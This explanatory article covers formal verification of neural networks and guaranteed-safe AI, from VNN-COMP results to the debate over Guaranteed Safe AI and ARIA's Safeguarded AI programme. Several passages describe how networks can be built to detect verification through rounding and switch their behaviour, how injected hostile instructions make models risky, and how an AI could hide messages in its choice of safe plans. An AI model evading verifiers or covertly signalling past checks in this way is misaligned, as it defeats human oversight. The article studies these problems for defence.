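Writing the abstract specification for seL4 took about four person-months, while the proof took 11 person-years. If AI systems could produce such proofs with almost no human effort, far more programs could have one. Somebody would still have to spend the four months deciding what the kernel should do, and the proof could be valid even if they decided badly.

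## Can a neural network be formally verified?

The seL4 team could find the kernel's invariants because people had written the kernel and knew why each part was supposed to work. Nobody writes a neural network's weights, and usually nobody can explain why they give good answers. Most verification tools for networks therefore work without an explanation, by calculating limits on what a network can output for a given set of inputs and checking that everything within those limits is acceptable.

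The standard problem starts with a network with fixed weights, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. The task is to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the region, or to find a counterexample. For an image classifier, the region might contain every image that differs from a photograph of a stop sign by at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel, and the condition might be that the network still labels the image "stop sign". There are far too many such images to try them all.

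### A finite number of cases

Many networks use ReLU as their simple fixed function. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The rest of the network only multiplies by weights and adds. If we know which ReLUs receive a positive number, we can replace those with their inputs and the others with 0, which turns the whole network into a linear formula. Linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest value of a linear formula within linear limits, then shows whether the output can break the condition.

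Each ReLU has two settings, so a network with *k* of them has at most 2^*k* combinations. An algorithm that checks every combination will always finish with the right answer if linear inequalities describe the region and the condition. Networks with other functions may not divide into linear cases, but one could still in principle check every input, as Melo and colleagues noted. The question is therefore decidable for any fixed network. The obstacle is the amount of work, since a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

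### A network small enough to verify by hand

Suppose a network takes a number *x* between −1 and 1 and computes

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

We want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. A person can see that *y* is *x* with any minus sign removed, so it never exceeds 1, but a verification tool can use only the weights.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a range of possible values through the network one layer at a time. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1, and *y* lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove that *y* ≤ 1.5. The method ignores the fact that both ReLUs depend on the same *x*, so it allows *y* to reach 2, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1.

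We can fix this by splitting the region at *x* = 0. If *x* is at least 0, the first ReLU outputs *x* and the second outputs 0, so *y* is at most 1. If *x* is at most 0, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −*x*, so *y* is again at most 1. The two halves cover every *x*, so the proof is complete.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2, which runs from 0 at *z* = −1 to 1 at *z* = 1. Therefore

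*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1.

This method, called linear bound propagation, keeps a formula in *x* for each unit instead of just a range, so the two *x* terms cancel.

Branch and bound combines bounds with splitting:

1. Calculate bounds on the output for the region. If they meet the condition, this region is finished.
2. If they don't, look for a counterexample. If there is one, the property is false and the search is over.
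3. Otherwise split the region in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by assuming that a certain ReLU's input is positive in one part and negative in the other. Go back to step 1 for each part.

If we asked for a proof that *y* ≤ 0.9, for instance, step 2 would turn up *x* = 1.

A checker that relies only on bounds is sound but incomplete, since the bounds may be too loose to prove something true. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says such methods can make "stupid mistakes" for this reason but work well in practice. Adding splitting makes the method complete for ReLU networks, because the bounds are exact once every ReLU is fixed as on or off. The developers of PyRAT, a tool described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), say it will return a true or false result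 for such networks "given enough time".

That time can be very long, because the number of cases may double with every ReLU the tool has to split. Some combinations never occur, however. The two ReLUs above have four combinations of settings, but their inputs can't both be positive. The tool also doesn't have to split a ReLU whose input has the same sign throughout the region. In a small region around one photograph, many ReLUs may keep the same setting, so the size of the region matters as well as the size of the network.

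### Collision avoidance and the worst case

The best-known early success involved ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small networks to advise on turns. Each had 300 ReLUs in six layers, took five numbers describing the state of the aircraft, and scored each of five possible pieces of advice. The system followed the advice with the lowest score.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues used these networks in *Reluplex* (2017) to test a new algorithm, which could handle networks about ten times the size that earlier methods could. Earlier tools split every ReLU into two cases, so the number of possibilities grew exponentially, as *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains. Reluplex solves the linear part of the problem first and delays handling the ReLUs for as long as it can. It can often ignore many of them altogether,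 as *DeepSafe* (2017) notes.

Researchers still use these networks to test verification tools. The tools must check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on a single network each, which makes 186 problems. In the original work, some took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. At this year's competition for verification tools, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47, so about a quarter of the claims were false.

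Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows why it is so hard. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause on a list holds. A typical clause is "*a* or *b* or not *c*". Computer scientists know of no method that solves all such puzzles quickly, and most think there is none.

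Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause above fails only if *a* and *b* are 0 and *c* is 1. We can represent the clause by ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*), which is 1 in that case and 0 for every other choice of zeros and ones. To rule out values in between, we add *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for each input *x*, which is 0 when *x* is 0 or 1 and positive when *x* is strictly between them. The network's output is the sum of all these terms, so it is 0 if the inputs solve the puzzle and positive otherwise. Proving that the output is positive for all inputs from 0 to 1 therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution. A verification tool that was always right and always fast would solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

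Particular networks may still be much easier to verify than the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 puzzles encoded in a similar way, with up to 100 variables each. Half of the puzzles had a solution. Four tools got all 100 puzzles right, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

How hard it is to prove a property of a network depends heavily on how the network is built, not only on what it computes. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more ReLUs whose inputs can be either positive or negative, which makes the same property harder to prove.

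### What the tools can prove

The neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, has taken place every year since 2020. In 2026 the main part had 3,373 problems about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which had also won in 2025, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 problems and found a counterexample in 1,182. It uses linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors.

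| Networks | Number of weights | What the tools had to prove | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | The label stays the same for a range of encoded sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | About 13,000 | The scores meet a condition for given ranges of the five inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
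| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the pixels | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all of the pixels change | 18 of 18 |

Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 problems solved. Two people built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PyRAT came third with 2,679. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and calculates bounds but never splits a region, solved 1,551. Only 544 of those were proofs, so splitting accounts for a good part of what the best tools achieve.

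The main part contains only problems that at least half of the participants voted to include, so the 94% figure is not a success rate for networks in general. α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 problems that one of the organisers had chosen partly for their difficulty. These problems concern classifiers trained specifically to make proofs about them easier, but such training doesn't guarantee a useful result. One of these networks labelled 84% of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66% of the test images that the label was correct and that changes of up to 2/255 in the pixels wouldn't alter it. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

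The tools can also be wrong. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless somebody produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, beating α,β-CROWN by a wide margin. The people who set these problems had removed most of the ones with known counterexamples, so a mistaken claim would probably have gone unnoticed. Elsewhere in the main part, the judges penalised ten of ACT's answers. Even α,β-CROWN was penalised for one answer, in a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope that the tools will eventually have to supply proofs that a separate program can check, as Isabelle does for seL4.

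Current language models are far larger than any of these networks. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark puts a large one at "a trillion parameters or so", most of them weights. That is about 7,000 times the size of VGGNet16. The vision transformers are a better comparison because language models are also transformers, which use more complicated functions than ReLU. These vision transformers have only two or three layers, and a model with a trillion weights is about 13 million times as large as they are.

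The proofs about VGGNet16 also cover only a narrow range of inputs. Each one concerns changes to a single picture, while people usually want to know how a language model will respond to any request.

### When the chip doesn't do exact arithmetic

Most verification tools prove properties of a network that calculates with exact numbers, but real chips round the result of every step. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. A graphics processor divides long sums into parts that it adds at the same time, so the order of addition, and therefore the result, can change with the chip or the software.

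Floating-point errors are usually tiny, but a proof has to cover every input in the region, and someone can search for an input where the errors matter. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs to an existing network that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness results. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

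One response is to make the verification tool allow for rounding in its own calculations, so that its bounds are sure to contain the exact answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this isn't enough, because the deployed network doesn't compute the exact answer. They built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its additions, and change their behavior accordingly. With these networks, they misled every tool they tested.

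For example, if a network subtracts 100 from the sum above, the result is 0 on one machine and 1 on another, and later layers can use that difference to switch on any behaviour the designer wants. The network would detect verification from the verifier's arithmetic, much as Volkswagen's software detected a test from the steering wheel.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a switch, and a wide margin helps with ordinary networks. We proved that *y* is at most 1 when the requirement was 1.5, so the rounding errors would have to add up to 0.5 to cause a violation. But the margin guarantees the requirement is met only if someone has also proved that the rounding errors stay within it for every order in which the chip might do the sums. Szász and colleagues expect guarantees for deployed networks to take much more computation than guarantees for idealised ones.

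The competition's organisers have to decide what to do when a tool's result differs from what a chip computes. In earlier years, they accepted counterexamples slightly outside the region, so one tool could correctly prove a property and another could still get credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the region, and the organisers run it through the network with a fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that the outcome in borderline cases still depends on how the machine does the arithmetic.

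### What is worth proving?

Robustness to small changes is easy to write down. If *x* is a photograph and *ε* is the largest permitted change, the network must give the same label to every image *x*′ for which

|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every pixel *i*.

This is one reason researchers have proved it so often. The requirement is modest, because moving the camera slightly may change many pixels by more than *ε*. One set of problems in the competition deals with camera movements directly, but only with shifts of about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

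Engineers can write specifications that cover more situations when a few numbers fully describe each one. Another set of problems concerns networks meant to certify that a controller will keep a simple machine within safe limits. Two to six numbers describe the machine's state, and each claim covers every state within given bounds. The winning tool solved all 12 problems, proving six claims and finding counterexamples to the other six. Such a proof also relies on a description of how the machine moves, so whether it holds for the real machine depends on how accurate that description is.

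For other properties, researchers put a second network into the specification. In one set of problems, a network generates an image of a vehicle at a requested distance. Nobody has a formula for how far away a vehicle in an image looks, so the second network estimates it. The tools must then prove that this estimate stays close to the requested distance. A successful proof shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong about the distance.

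Specifying what to prove about a language model is much harder. "The model does not deceive its users" is a claim about what the model treats as true, what it tells people and what they will believe as a result. No accepted formula defines any of these in terms of weights and words. Someone could train another model to detect deception and prove that this detector never flags the first model's output, but that would be a proof about the detector's verdicts. As with the judge that Melo and colleagues proposed, the difficulty would be in making the detector accurate.

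### Guarantees for language models

The sentence classifiers in the table come from an attempt to prove something about language anyway. One recognises when people ask a chatbot whether it is human, and another medical questions. For each sentence, the researchers generated variations with the same meaning. An existing language model turned each of these into a list of 30 numbers, and the classifier had to give the right label everywhere in the smallest box that contained all the lists.

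The best tools proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples for the other 662. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. But someone may phrase the question in a new way that falls outside the box. The proof also covers only the small classifier, with its 128 ReLUs, not the language model that produced the numbers.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a different kind of guarantee for language models with billions of weights. It calculates limits on the probability that a model's response to one particular prompt will satisfy a fixed rule. The rule can be a search for forbidden text or a trained classifier, as long as it always gives the same verdict on the same response.

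The method uses the model's own probabilities for the next word. Suppose a model has a 0.7 probability of replying to a request with just "No" and a 0.2 probability of starting its reply with "Sure". The other 0.1 is spread over thousands of other beginnings. If the rule accepts "No", the probability of an acceptable response is at least 0.7. The method then explores the responses that start with "Sure" and finds some that the rule rejects, with a total probability of 0.15. The probability of an acceptable response is now between 0.7 and 0.85, whatever the unexplored responses contain.

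The method always explores the most probable unfinished response next. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order can process all the responses above a given probability with fewer model calculations. They tested the method on five models with 4 to 70 billion weights, looking for private data, insecure code and abusive language in the responses. A prompt counted as risky if the probability of an acceptable response was below a set threshold. For the same amount of computation, the method proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling-based method did.

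They also drew hostile instructions at random from a fixed source and put them in front of the same requests. They concluded with 95% confidence that, for every model and every task, at least 42% of the instructions from this source made the model risky. They proved the limits for each prompt, but the step from the sampled instructions to the rest is statistical, like the rule of three.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a lower limit on the probability that a model will respond harmfully to a prompt, even when such responses are rare. They compare the model's internal activity during harmful and harmless responses to the prompt, and use the difference to steer the model towards harmful ones. They then calculate how probable each harmful response they found would be without steering. The true probability of harm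 must be at least the sum of these probabilities. If the steering works badly, the limit will be lower but still valid. For one of their prompts, ordinary sampling at a moderate level of randomness had produced no harmful responses, so it could only give a lower limit of zero.

Wadhwa and colleagues point out that this can prove that a model is unsafe, but never that it is safe. Their method can do both, as long as the responses it has explored account for enough of the total probability. Covering enough of the probability is much harder when responses are long. If each word of a 100-word response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003, so the method may explore thousands of responses and still leave most of the probability unexplored.

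Both methods run the model a great many times, so they don't show that one can avoid running it. They do avoid sampling error, because they use the exact probability of each response instead of counting how often it comes up. Their guarantees cover how often a model breaks a rule on one prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-word prompts, so nobody can extend such a guarantee to all prompts by checking each one.

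### Verifying a program instead of the network

Tegmark wants to avoid these difficulties by not using the network at all. In the approach he and Steve Omohundro propose, people write a specification, and a powerful AI system produces a program and a proof that the program meets it. If no AI system can write the program directly, people can train a network to do the task, then have another AI system work out what the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark argues that machine learning is good at finding algorithms, but that people don't have to run those algorithms as neural networks.

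He and Ziming Liu tried this with binary addition. They took a network that reads the digits one after another and trained it until it added perfectly. An automatic procedure then analyzed the network and produced a Python program that does the same thing. They translated the program into Dafny and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those that never came up in training.

Tegmark calls this a toy example. *Opening the AI black box* (2024), a paper from his group on extracting programs from networks, describes provably safe AI as its ultimate goal. He thinks extraction could work for language models because most of their weights store facts, not algorithms. If researchers could move the facts into a database, they would only have to prove things about the small part that remains. Nobody has yet separated a large language model this way. A model's decisions may also depend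 on which facts it uses, so a proof about the remaining part would need assumptions about the database.

The Dafny proof covers the extracted program, not the network. That is enough if people use the program, but if they keep using the network, they must also prove that the two always agree, which is another network verification problem.

Binary addition also has a one-line specification, and programmers knew how to do it long before neural networks existed. Extraction would be most valuable for tasks that nobody knows how to program, such as recognising a pedestrian or giving sensible advice. For these tasks, nobody has yet written a specification that an extracted program could be proved to meet.

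## Can an AI system be proved safe in the world it acts in?

Tegmark and Omohundro propose replacing networks with verified programs, and they also want proofs to control the machines that act on those programs' output. A proof about a program covers only its output, but the harm people fear from AI usually comes later, when the output steers a car, changes a power station's settings or goes into a machine that makes DNA.

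### Machines that won't act without a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that every dangerous machine should contain secure hardware that checks a mathematical proof before the machine acts. A graphics chip would run a program only if it came with a proof that it obeyed the chip's rules. A drone wouldn't take off without a proof that its flight was safe. They call this a provable contract. Other contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by setting out a voting procedure.

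As with proof-carrying code, nobody would have to trust the author, so an AI system could write the programs and the proofs, but not the checker. A checker can be small enough for people to examine line by line. A checker for the proof language Metamath has about 300 lines of Python.

Tegmark and Omohundro's most ambitious example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it and spreads it with drones. They propose safeguards at every stage. Design software would release only designs that were "provably safe for humans", chips wouldn't run uncertified AI programs, and neither the laboratory's DNA machine nor the drones would work without a proof of safety. They know that a requirement like "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise, so they suggest starting with requirements that are fairly simple to state formally, such as keeping anyone without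 valid credentials out of a computer.

Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" in their paper's title. They base "only" on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation that fits them. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may well find it.

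But if a property can't be proved from the axioms, the theorem guarantees only that some situation fitting them violates the property, and that needn't be the actual situation. Suppose a description of a robot and its room omits that the door is locked. The robot can't get out, but nobody can prove that from the description. A property may also have a proof that nobody has found, in which case there is no violation for an AI to discover. The paper's practical point is stronger. When a capable attacker is looking for flaws, it is risky to assume there are none just because the designers haven't found any.

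### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, bring this plan and several related ones under one definition. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors. A guaranteed safe AI system, as they define it, combines an AI with

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings,
- a safety specification, which states which of these effects are acceptable,
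- and a verifier, which produces evidence that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The evidence may be a proof that a violation is impossible, or a proven upper limit on its probability. The definition also allows an estimate of that limit, as long as the estimate is guaranteed to approach the true value as the computer runs longer.

The world model is necessary because a rule about outputs rarely captures what people care about. The instruction "accelerate", for example, is harmless on an empty road but could kill someone at a busy crossing. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that a world model may be simpler than the AI that acts in it, as the rules of chess are simpler than a good chess player. If so, describing the world and checking each action against that description may be easier than working out what a network has learned.

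They grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked. Here are some of the levels.

| Part | Low | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 1: human judges follow their intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
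| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proven limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the search can stop after a finite time and report how much it hasn't covered. But a good verifier can't make up for a bad world model, because even a flawless level 10 proof that relied on a level 1 model would apply only to a simulator that nobody can inspect.

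### One adjustment to a power grid

Suppose an AI system manages electric car charging in one district, and the district's supply cable can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW). The meter reads 90 MW. Wind power is plentiful, so the AI proposes letting the cars draw an extra 4 MW for the next ten minutes.

The specification is that the load on the cable stays at or below 100 MW during those ten minutes. The world model consists of three ranges. The meter is accurate to within 1 MW, other demand will rise by at most 3 MW, and the cars will draw within 5% of what the AI tells them to. The verifier adds the worst cases, 91 + 3 + 4.2 = 98.2 MW, and approves the action. If the AI had asked for 7 MW, the total would have been 101.35 MW and the verifier would have blocked the action, even though it would probably have done no harm.

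The verifier never examines the AI's weights, so it avoids the difficulty of verifying a large network. But it has proved only that the load will stay within the limit if the three ranges are right. Suppose demand climbs by 8 MW at half-time in a televised football final, as people put their kettles on. The cable then carries 102 MW. The proof contains no mistake, but it applies to a model in which demand couldn't rise that much.

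Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the difference. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each step, then a system that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

A controller that makes a decision every ten minutes makes 52,560 a year. If *ε* is one in 100,000, the formula gives 59% for the whole year, and if *ε* is one in a million, it gives 95%.

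*ε* has to be estimated by comparing the model with the real grid. By the rule of three, showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million ten-minute periods without an error, or 57 years on one cable. A hundred similar cables would provide the data in about seven months if their errors were independent, but an event such as a football final affects all of them at once.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong, and a simple backup system that can take over. In the example, the monitor would raise the alarm once other demand had risen by more than 3 MW, when the cable was carrying about 97 MW. If the backup then stopped the extra charging before demand rose by another 3 MW, the load would stay below 100 MW. After the full rise of 8 MW, it would be 98 MW. The backup would be too late if a neighbouring cable failed and all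 8 MW arrived at once.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), a defence of the approach by one of the 17 authors, describes a design that relies even more on the backup. The verifier only has to prove that the backup could still rescue the grid after the next couple of steps, not that the AI will always keep the grid safe. As soon as the verifier can't prove that a rescue would still be possible, the backup takes over.

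An AI that can take only safe actions might still use them to send hidden messages. If 1,024 charging plans would all pass the check, the choice among them can carry ten bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a solution that is provably the only correct one, which in this case could be the cheapest safe plan. The AI can then either give that plan or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. The time it takes to answer could carry more, so the designers would have to hold that constant too.

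### Does the model match the world?

Much of Ammann's post replies to Andrew Dickson's August 2024 critique of both papers. Dickson starts from the fact that proofs are about symbols. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers had formally checked that the onboard software would run as designed and wouldn't fail because of a bug. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Fetzer and Smith made much the same point about ordinary programs in the 1980s. Dickson concludes that proofs about AI will at best cover a simplified and uncertain picture of the world.

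Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that a model can be true without being exact. "Demand will rise by at most 3 MW" is true whether demand rises by 1 MW or 2.9 MW. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't. She also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the soft rubber hitting the ball, but replacing the rubber with three imaginary springs worked well enough for the robot to beat most people.

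The robot is weaker evidence than the cable, because a robot can beat most human players and still misjudge some shots. A safety guarantee would need a proven limit on the error of those springs, and Ammann notes that nobody has one.

Engineers routinely rely on imperfect models. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. This is a good argument for calculating before building. But better theory only lowered the failure rate, and engineers measured that rate by counting collapses.

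Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only shifts the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather they spent that time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. In the grid example, an engineer who reads "at most 3 MW" can object that it ignores football finals, which nobody could do if the assumption were implicit in a network's training data.

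In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds adds that monitoring the system in use is an excellent idea, but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee" but not of the design, because a guarantee that depends on a condition is more useful when something checks that condition.

### Viruses and initial conditions

The harms that people fear most are much harder to describe than the load on a cable. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to someone requires simulating the virus and the whole body over a number of years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds says that formally checking whether DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in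 microbiology.

Ammann answers that safety doesn't require precise prediction. To prove that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair lets the virus in. For each pair, the model would need to cover only a tiny patch of cell membrane. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells had 3,000 on their surfaces, one would have to check 90,000 pairs, which is a lot of work but far less than simulating a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, since they have to enter cells too.

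This shows that Dickson's full simulation isn't the only option, but Ammann concedes that the scheme as a whole is too hard for current technology. Each of the 90,000 checks would need a proven limit on how strongly two proteins can interact. The checks would also cover only one kind of harm. A DNA sequence that couldn't enter a human cell might still code for a poison or damage crops.

Omohundro gives a different answer in another comment on the post. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make anything else. This is much more realistic to prove, because the machine would be comparing an order with a list. The board would have to rely on experiments and judgement to decide which sequences are safe. It would also have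 to consider whether someone could join several harmless sequences into a dangerous one.

Even a perfect model needs data on the present state of whatever it describes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the laws of physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Dickson objects that collecting such data is often the hardest part of building a model. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

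Ammann again replies that a range is enough. That is true for the cable, where an error of 1 MW in the meter adds 1 MW to the worst case, but not for systems where small differences grow quickly. If the uncertainty doubles at every step, an error of 1 grows to more than 1,000 after ten steps, and the range soon includes both safe and disastrous outcomes. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit systems dominated by such chaotic behaviour, or problems that depend on what individual people do.

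Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that good enough models must be possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if the world were predictable enough to plan in. But the AI needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, while the verifier's model has to cover every action the AI might propose. Some disasters also need very little prediction, since someone who releases a dangerous virus doesn't have to know who will catch it.

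### Will AI help in time?

AI systems have become much better at writing proofs, but Dickson argues that writing the world model and the specification is harder, and that there is little sign of AI transforming that work. If only a superintelligence can do it, the help will come too late. Tegmark and Omohundro have a similar worry about one of their own methods. An AI may need to reach AGI level before it can turn everything it knows into ordinary code, and some researchers think it will be too late by then.

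Ammann expects help sooner, from assistants that do for mathematical models what programming assistants do for code. They could suggest changes to a model or find cases in which a specification has surprising consequences. People would still write and check the models, so that an untrustworthy assistant couldn't introduce a false assumption. Her evidence includes a rise in scores from 26% to 63% in one year on a test of automated theorem proving, though this is evidence about proofs, which Dickson had already conceded.

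Hatfield-Dodds also expects verified software to face competition. He likes the idea of using AI to write it, but thinks that machine learning will remain better at some tasks and that people will want to use it for them. He also doubts that an AI which only answers questions would stay that way, because somebody could repeatedly ask it for the best next action and pass each answer to a robot. Omohundro agrees that this is easy to do, and says that it is why the machines themselves need protection. That makes the problem political rather than mathematical, since protecting some machines doesn't help if people can buy others without the protection.

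### What the papers promised

Some of this disagreement is about what the papers claimed. Dickson thinks supporters of the approach promise failure rates of zero for complex AI systems in the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro gave him good reason to think so. They wrote that anyone who wants to be sure that an AI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons must refuse to run it without a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is more cautious and allows guarantees that only limit the probability of failure. Ammann adds that the approach doesn't claim to offer complete safety and isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots, so she and Dickson largely agree on these points.

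The dispute about DNA is partly of this kind. As supporters say, the 2024 paper does propose the narrower goal of a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. But it also proposes an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. Dickson's objection is a fair criticism of this broader proposal but doesn't apply to the narrower one.

Hatfield-Dodds complains that supporters cite closed, well-understood settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI to argue that it is important. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to a lot of protection, especially if they secure power grids, water supplies and computer networks.

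Whether models can be both sound and useful is an empirical question. Widening a model's ranges enough will always make it sound, but can also make it useless. If the model allows for a 20 MW rise in other demand on the cable, the worst case is 111 MW before any car starts charging, and the verifier can never approve anything. Hatfield-Dodds doesn't believe that useful sound models are feasible for the problems that matter, and has asked for a demonstration.

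### A £59 million test that changed course

In 2024, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, started its Safeguarded AI programme to provide demonstrations. The programme began with £59 million and David Dalrymple as director. One group of teams would build tools for writing models and checking proofs, another would train AI systems to use the tools, and a third would apply them to real problems.

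Nine teams received funding for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project, SAGEflex, resembles the example above on a national scale. It aims to use AI systems that learn to make local decisions together to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Grid operators hadn't adopted this kind of AI because it lacked safety guarantees, so the team planned to write specifications, a graded series of test problems and software for comparing solutions.

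In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the strand that would have trained specialised AI systems. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools instead.

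ARIA then also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in the physical world. On the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA explains that the original aim was to show companies a safer way to offer powerful AI than through a general-purpose chat service. This assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, and ARIA says events have proved that wrong. Existing projects would run to their planned end, and a few might get extensions. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

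Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan as revised in May, also gives a political reason. The first plan was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. Ammann now thinks international agreement is unlikely to come in time, so the programme aims to make society harder to attack, starting with computer security. The first demonstration may be a verified firewall for the internet connections that have replaced dedicated wires in power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

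There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack in practice. In an earlier programme, the American defence research agency DARPA put verified components, including the seL4 kernel, into real vehicles. The components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even in a helicopter that carries a crew. The obstacle then was the amount of human work required, which AI may now reduce. In its latest call for proposals, which closed in July 2026, ARIA sought teams to build and verify security-critical software and others to try to break it.

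Physical systems remain a later goal. For these, Ammann is interested in neural certificates, functions that a network learns and a verifier checks. Suppose a controller halves a machine's distance *x* from its target at every step. The function *x*² then falls to a quarter of its value at each step, which proves that the machine will approach the target. For a complicated machine, nobody may be able to write down a function that always falls, but a network might learn one. The verifier must still check that the function falls from every state in the region the proof covers, and this check relies on a model of how the machine moves.

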